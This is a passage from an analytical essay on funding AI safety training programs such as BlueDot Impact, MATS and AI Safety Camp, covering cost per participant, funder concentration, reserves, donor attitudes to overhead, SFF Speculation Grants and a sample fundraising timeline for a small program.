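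Placement fees would encourage training programs to steer graduates towards the employers that pay them, which are usually AI companies rather than small nonprofits or governments. They also give programs a reason to exaggerate their results. In 2024, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau penalized BloomTech, a coding school that took a share of its graduates' later salaries, partly for overstating how many of them found jobs.

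AI companies mostly sponsor training programs with access to their models. MATS estimates the value of such gifts at $35,000 from Anthropic in 2024, $100,000 from Google in 2025 and $120,000 from OpenAI in 2026. These gifts save money on computing but cannot be used to pay salaries. Free access to one company's models also makes fellows more likely to study those models.

Contracts and government grants pay for specified work, like the tests Apart Research ran for the EU AI Office, and training rarely qualifies. AI Forge, a US government program listed by Manifund, offers about $1.5 million for a year's work, but a university has to lead the research. Governments also often pay after the work is done. A group that spends $16,700 a month, bills every quarter and then waits three months for payment will have spent about $100,000 of its own money before the first payment arrives.

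### BlueDot Impact and MATS

BlueDot teaches thousands of people the basics, while MATS supports a few hundred people doing full-time research with a mentor. The table draws on BlueDot Impact's *About us* and its 2024 appeal, MATS's donation records, and a fundraising post by Ryan Kidd of MATS.

| | BlueDot Impact | MATS |
|---|---|---|
| People trained | 3,500 in 2024, over 10,000 in total | 100 fellows twice a year in 2025, 446 alumni by then |
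| Cost per person | about £550 expected for 2024 | $40,800 for each additional fellow |
| Raised in 2024 | $5 million | $6.2 million |
| Raised in 2025 | $25 million | $20.9 million |

At 2024 exchange rates, one extra place at MATS cost as much as nearly 60 places at BlueDot. The cost per student of an online course depends heavily on how many people take it. BlueDot put its cost at £1,200 per student in 2023, when it taught about 800 people, and expected that figure to fall by more than half as it grew to 3,000 students. At MATS, each new fellow needs housing, meals, a stipend and a mentor.

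Cost per participant is a weak guide to which program uses money better. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* gives a cost of about £440 per student for a course that made 342 offers. BlueDot later found that 18 of the students were working on AI safety when they started and 123 were doing so two years later. If the course caused the whole increase of 105, it spent about £1,400 per additional person working in the field, but if it caused only a tenth of the increase, it spent about £14,000.

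Kidd reports that 80% of MATS alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety. At $40,800 per place, that comes to $51,000 for each alumnus working in the field. But MATS picks people who are already close to doing research, and many would have become researchers without it. Neither MATS nor BlueDot compares its participants with similar people who did not take part, so nobody can say which program produces more researchers per dollar. The programs also depend on each other, since some people take a BlueDot course before applying to MATS.

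More funding has made MATS more expensive to run. MATS moved to three fellowships a year and offered a stipend of $5,000 a month for autumn 2026 (MATS, 2026). For winter 2027, it offers a stipend of $6,400 a month and up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical projects (MATS, 2026). Over 12 weeks, the stipend and the maximum computing budget come to about $60,000 per fellow, before housing and meals. Not all fellows will use the full computing budget, but the $40,800 figure is probably out of date.

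MATS has also become much more dependent on one source. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures provided 65% of its cash donations in 2024 and 96% in 2025. Donations from everyone else fell from $2.2 million to $0.9 million. However, $1.5 million of the $2.2 million came from MATS's former fiscal sponsor and may have included money that others gave earlier. The $0.9 million would pay for about 21 extra fellows.

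BlueDot was in a similar position in 2025, when its grant from Coefficient Giving was about as large as the total it reported raising that year. It has now raised $71 million, some of which it passes on as grants. But according to Manifund, it grew from 6 to 20 staff in six months and plans to reach about 50 within a year. If each position cost as much as Forethought's, 50 staff would cost $16 million a year, nearly twice what the Coefficient Giving grant provides annually. At that rate, three years of funding from the grant would last less than two.

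### Whether several sources are safer than one

Advisers usually tell nonprofits to diversify their income. In 2019, ChiaKo Hung and Mark Hager combined 40 studies of whether this works and found that nonprofits with more kinds of income were in better financial health, but only slightly. Most such studies compare broad categories, such as donations and fees, so they cannot show whether relying on five foundations is safer than relying on one. Healthy organizations may also find it easier to attract new kinds of income, in which case the benefit of diversifying is even smaller.

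Relying on one type of funder can help a nonprofit grow. In 2007, William Foster and Gail Fine looked at 144 US nonprofits founded since 1970 that had reached $50 million in annual revenue, and found that most had raised the bulk of their money from one type of funder. Because they studied only successful organizations, their sample left out any that had relied on one type of funder and closed.

As with two funders, the benefit of having four depends on whether the program can shrink. Suppose a program with a $200,000 budget has either one funder or four that each give $50,000, and each funder has an 80% chance of renewing, independently of the others. The table shows the chance that the program gets enough to continue.

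| Smallest budget it can run on | One funder | Four funders |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 80% | 41% |
| $150,000 | 80% | 82% |
| $100,000 | 80% | 97% |

Having four funders instead of one makes the program much safer only if it can survive on half its budget, but much more likely to fail if it needs the full amount.

Having more funders also takes up more time. If applications, calls and reports take 60 hours a year per funder, four funders take 240 hours. If one application in four succeeds and each takes 20 hours, going from one funder to four takes 12 applications, or another 240 hours. The first-year total of 480 hours is about 13% of the working time of a team of two. BlueDot could hire someone to do this work.

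A two-person program with one funder committed for three years should probably spend its time on teaching rather than fundraising until about a year before the commitment ends, then start looking for a second funder. A program whose only funder decides every year has more reason to start looking immediately, and it should also work out what it would cut if it got half the money.

### Reserves and the dislike of overhead

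A second funder takes months to find, so a program also needs cash to cover the wait:

reserve = monthly spending × longest likely gap between grants

A program that costs $200,000 a year spends about $16,700 a month. If its funder refuses to renew, it might apply to Coefficient Giving, which aims to answer training programs within three months and then takes about another month to pay. The program would need about $67,000 in reserve to cover those four months. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) says its main rounds take six to eight months, so a program relying on one would need $100,000 to $133,000. These amounts assume that the next application succeeds. To survive a second refusal, a program would need about twice as much.

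Few small programs have this much. AI Safety Camp did not have this much when it had to freeze a year of salaries. According to its Manifund page, its operations coordinator had to leave.

Restricted grants make saving difficult. Suppose a grant pays $100,000 for a course plus 15% for indirect costs, but the program's real indirect costs are $25,000. The program must cover the remaining $10,000 with unrestricted donations, the only money it could have saved. Each additional restricted grant on these terms further reduces what it can save.

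Donors add to the problem because many dislike paying for overhead. Uri Gneezy, Elizabeth Keenan and Ayelet Gneezy tested this in 2014 with letters asking 40,000 people who had given to similar causes to help fund a charity's $20,000 education project. Three of the four versions of the letter mentioned $10,000 from a private donor, but each described a different use for it.

| What the letter said about the $10,000 | Share who gave | Total given |
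|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.4% | $8,040 |
| It was seed money | 4.8% | $13,220 |
| It would match donations 1:1 | 4.4% | $12,210 |
| It paid all the overhead | 8.6% | $23,120 |

Using an initial donation to cover overhead raised 75% more than announcing it as seed money. The average gift was about the same, so the difference came from more people giving. In a laboratory experiment by the same researchers, people avoided charities with high overhead unless someone else paid for it.

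A small program can use this result by asking its largest donor to pay for rent, accounting and additions to the reserve, then telling other donors that their gifts will go to the course. This has to be true, so the program should not say it if the large donor gave general support and the program also spends that money on the course. The approach may work less well in AI safety, where donors who compare groups by their results have less reason to care how the accounts divide the costs, but nobody seems to have tested this.

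### Longer grants and proper endings

Funders can do more about this financial fragility than programs can. A program whose only funder renews 80% of its grants has a 33% chance of getting through five annual renewals. With three-year grants, it would face one renewal in the same six years, and its chance would be 80%. The real gap is probably smaller, because a funder that has had three years to become disappointed may renew fewer grants. Three-year grants also require the funder to keep paying for weak programs until the grants end.

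A compromise is for the funder to decide each year whether to fund the year after next. A program would then always know at least a year ahead if its funding was going to end, and the funder would never be committed for more than two years.

The most prominent donor of large unrestricted gifts is MacKenzie Scott, the novelist and former wife of Amazon founder Jeff Bezos. She typically lets nonprofits use the money however they choose. The Center for Effective Philanthropy, a research group, surveyed recipients over three years. The median gift was $5 million, and in the group's 2025 report nearly 90% of recipients said the money had improved their long-term finances. Most recipients did not expect a financial cliff when the money ran out, though some other funders feared one.

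A $5 million gift could be expected to help. The surveys did not compare recipients with similar nonprofits that got nothing, Scott's advisers had picked organizations they considered strong, and the center had also received money from Scott. The findings still make it less likely that nonprofits waste large unrestricted gifts. But $5 million would fund a program that costs $200,000 a year for 25 years, so the findings don't show what two or three years of ordinary general support would do.

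When a funder withdraws, it can make a final grant. Open Philanthropy, for example, lists a $55,000 "Exit Grant" to the charity Animal Nepal. These grants need not be expensive. A funder that supports twenty programs at $200,000 each per year, and drops three a year with six months of final funding, would spend $300,000 a year on final grants, or 7.5% of its annual grants. Giving earlier notice would cost even less, since the funder would only have to decide sooner.

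Funders can also explain refusals quickly by keeping the explanations short. A funder could tick one of four boxes: doubts about quality, poor fit with its priorities, not enough money, or no time to investigate. Spending five minutes on each of the 548 applicants that grantmaking.ai did not fund would have taken about 46 hours. Some applicants would argue with the answer, which is one reason funders avoid giving any. But a program that knows it was turned down only because the funder had no time to investigate can tell other donors so.

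### Speculation Grants as a bridge

A program waiting for a funding decision may need only a few months of money. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* describes how the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) can provide it. About 40 people, called Speculators, have a combined budget of around $20 million, up from $4 million at launch. Any one of them can approve a grant without a committee, sometimes within a week. Most organizations then receive the money within a month.

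SFF later subtracts the grant from the amount recommended in its main round. If a program gets $50,000 early and is then recommended for $120,000, it receives another $70,000. If it is recommended for only $30,000, it keeps the $50,000 but gets nothing more.

The round also determines how much each Speculator can give in future. Suppose a Speculator with $400,000 makes a $50,000 grant. The round's evaluators, leaving out the Speculator's own opinion, judge that it did as much good as $30,000 spent on the best opportunity in the round. If Jaan Tallinn, who funds the program, has set aside enough to pay back twice the value that evaluators assign to grants, the Speculator gets $60,000 back and has $410,000. If the evaluators had valued the grant at $10,000, the Speculator would have $370,000.

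This rewards people for finding good projects early, but only projects that SFF's evaluators will also like. Speculators may still back other projects, at a cost to their budgets. Speculation Grants therefore do more to get SFF's money out sooner than to add an independent judgment of projects. A grant from a Speculator is also the only guaranteed way into the main round. More than 95% of the applications SFF evaluated in past rounds had one, so a program that no Speculator supports will probably miss both kinds of funding.

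Other fast money comes in smaller amounts. In a post about quick funders, Manifund describes how Leo Gao, an AI researcher, began making $10,000 grants and had soon made ten. One of these grants would keep a program that spends $200,000 a year going for 18 days. That may be enough if another funder has already approved a grant and the money is on its way.

### A plan for a program costing $200,000 a year

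Suppose a program runs two courses a year. Two permanent staff and the first course cost $140,000, and the second course adds $60,000. On March 1 the program has $150,000 in the bank, enough for nine months. The dates below assume that SFF keeps its 2026 calendar.

| Date | Cash left | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | $150,000 | Applies to Coefficient Giving and SFF |
| June 1 | $100,000 | Hears from Coefficient Giving and approaches large donors |
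| August 1 | $67,000 | Announces its lead gifts and opens a public campaign |
| September 1 | $50,000 | Confirms the next course or stops recruiting for it |
| October 1 | $33,000 | If SFF has also refused, gives staff notice |
| December 1 | $0 | Closes, if no money has come |

The program should announce a minimum of $140,000, the actual cost of the first course, and try to secure $120,000 of it privately before August. That is 60% of the full budget, while fundraising manuals recommend starting with 40% to 50% of the goal. Andreoni's model provides a better reason for choosing $120,000. If the most generous remaining donor would give $25,000, that donor can complete the minimum alone only if the lead gifts exceed $115,000. The $25,000 is a guess based on AI Safety Camp's largest gifts, which ranged from $12,000 to $40,000.

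The lead donors can promise money on the same condition as everyone else, so that nobody pays for a course that does not happen. If they have promised only $80,000 by August 1, the program should not open this campaign, because it would need $60,000 from the public, and two of AI Safety Camp's three campaigns raised less than that. It could instead publish a cheaper plan, such as an online course with one organizer, or begin closing while it still has four months of money.

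Once the $120,000 is in place, the public campaign needs only $20,000. The program should say so prominently, because the response to the disaster relief mailing was higher when the fund had reached 85% of its goal, almost exactly where this campaign would start. It should present the lead gifts as ordinary gifts rather than as matching funds, because in the opera experiment, offering the money as a match lowered what other people gave.

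An SFF matching pledge is different, because the program may not be able to get the same money without conditions. But AI Safety Camp appears to have left almost $50,000 of its $110,000 match unclaimed. A program that expects $40,000 from other donors should not ask for a 1:1 match of more than $40,000, and should not count any of the match towards the minimum until it has raised the donations needed to claim it.

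If the campaign does as well as AI Safety Camp's, it will raise $40,000 to $68,000, for a total of $160,000 to $188,000. The program should put the first $20,000 above the minimum into its reserve. At $20,000 a year, it would take a little over three years to reach the $67,000 target from the formula. The $20,000 is a guess about what donors will tolerate, and the overhead experiment suggests that the program should ask one large donor for it.

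That leaves at most $28,000 for the second course, less than half its cost. The program should therefore plan for one course and treat the second as a separate project with its own $60,000 minimum, in case SFF or another foundation makes up most of the difference in the autumn. If the program committed to both courses in August, its staff's salaries would depend on a grant that may not come.

If the campaign misses its minimum, the program will have $50,000 on September 1. It can reasonably wait until the end of the month for SFF's decision, because the date is known and the program would still have two months of money left. It should not wait for a funder that cannot say when it will decide. Two months is another guess, but it is far more than the Center for AI Policy had, and it should be enough to give staff notice, help the last participants finish their projects, and pass on teaching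 materials and contacts. If the program is a US charity, any remaining money has to go to another charitable purpose, so it could choose a recipient in advance, such as the program most likely to take its applicants.
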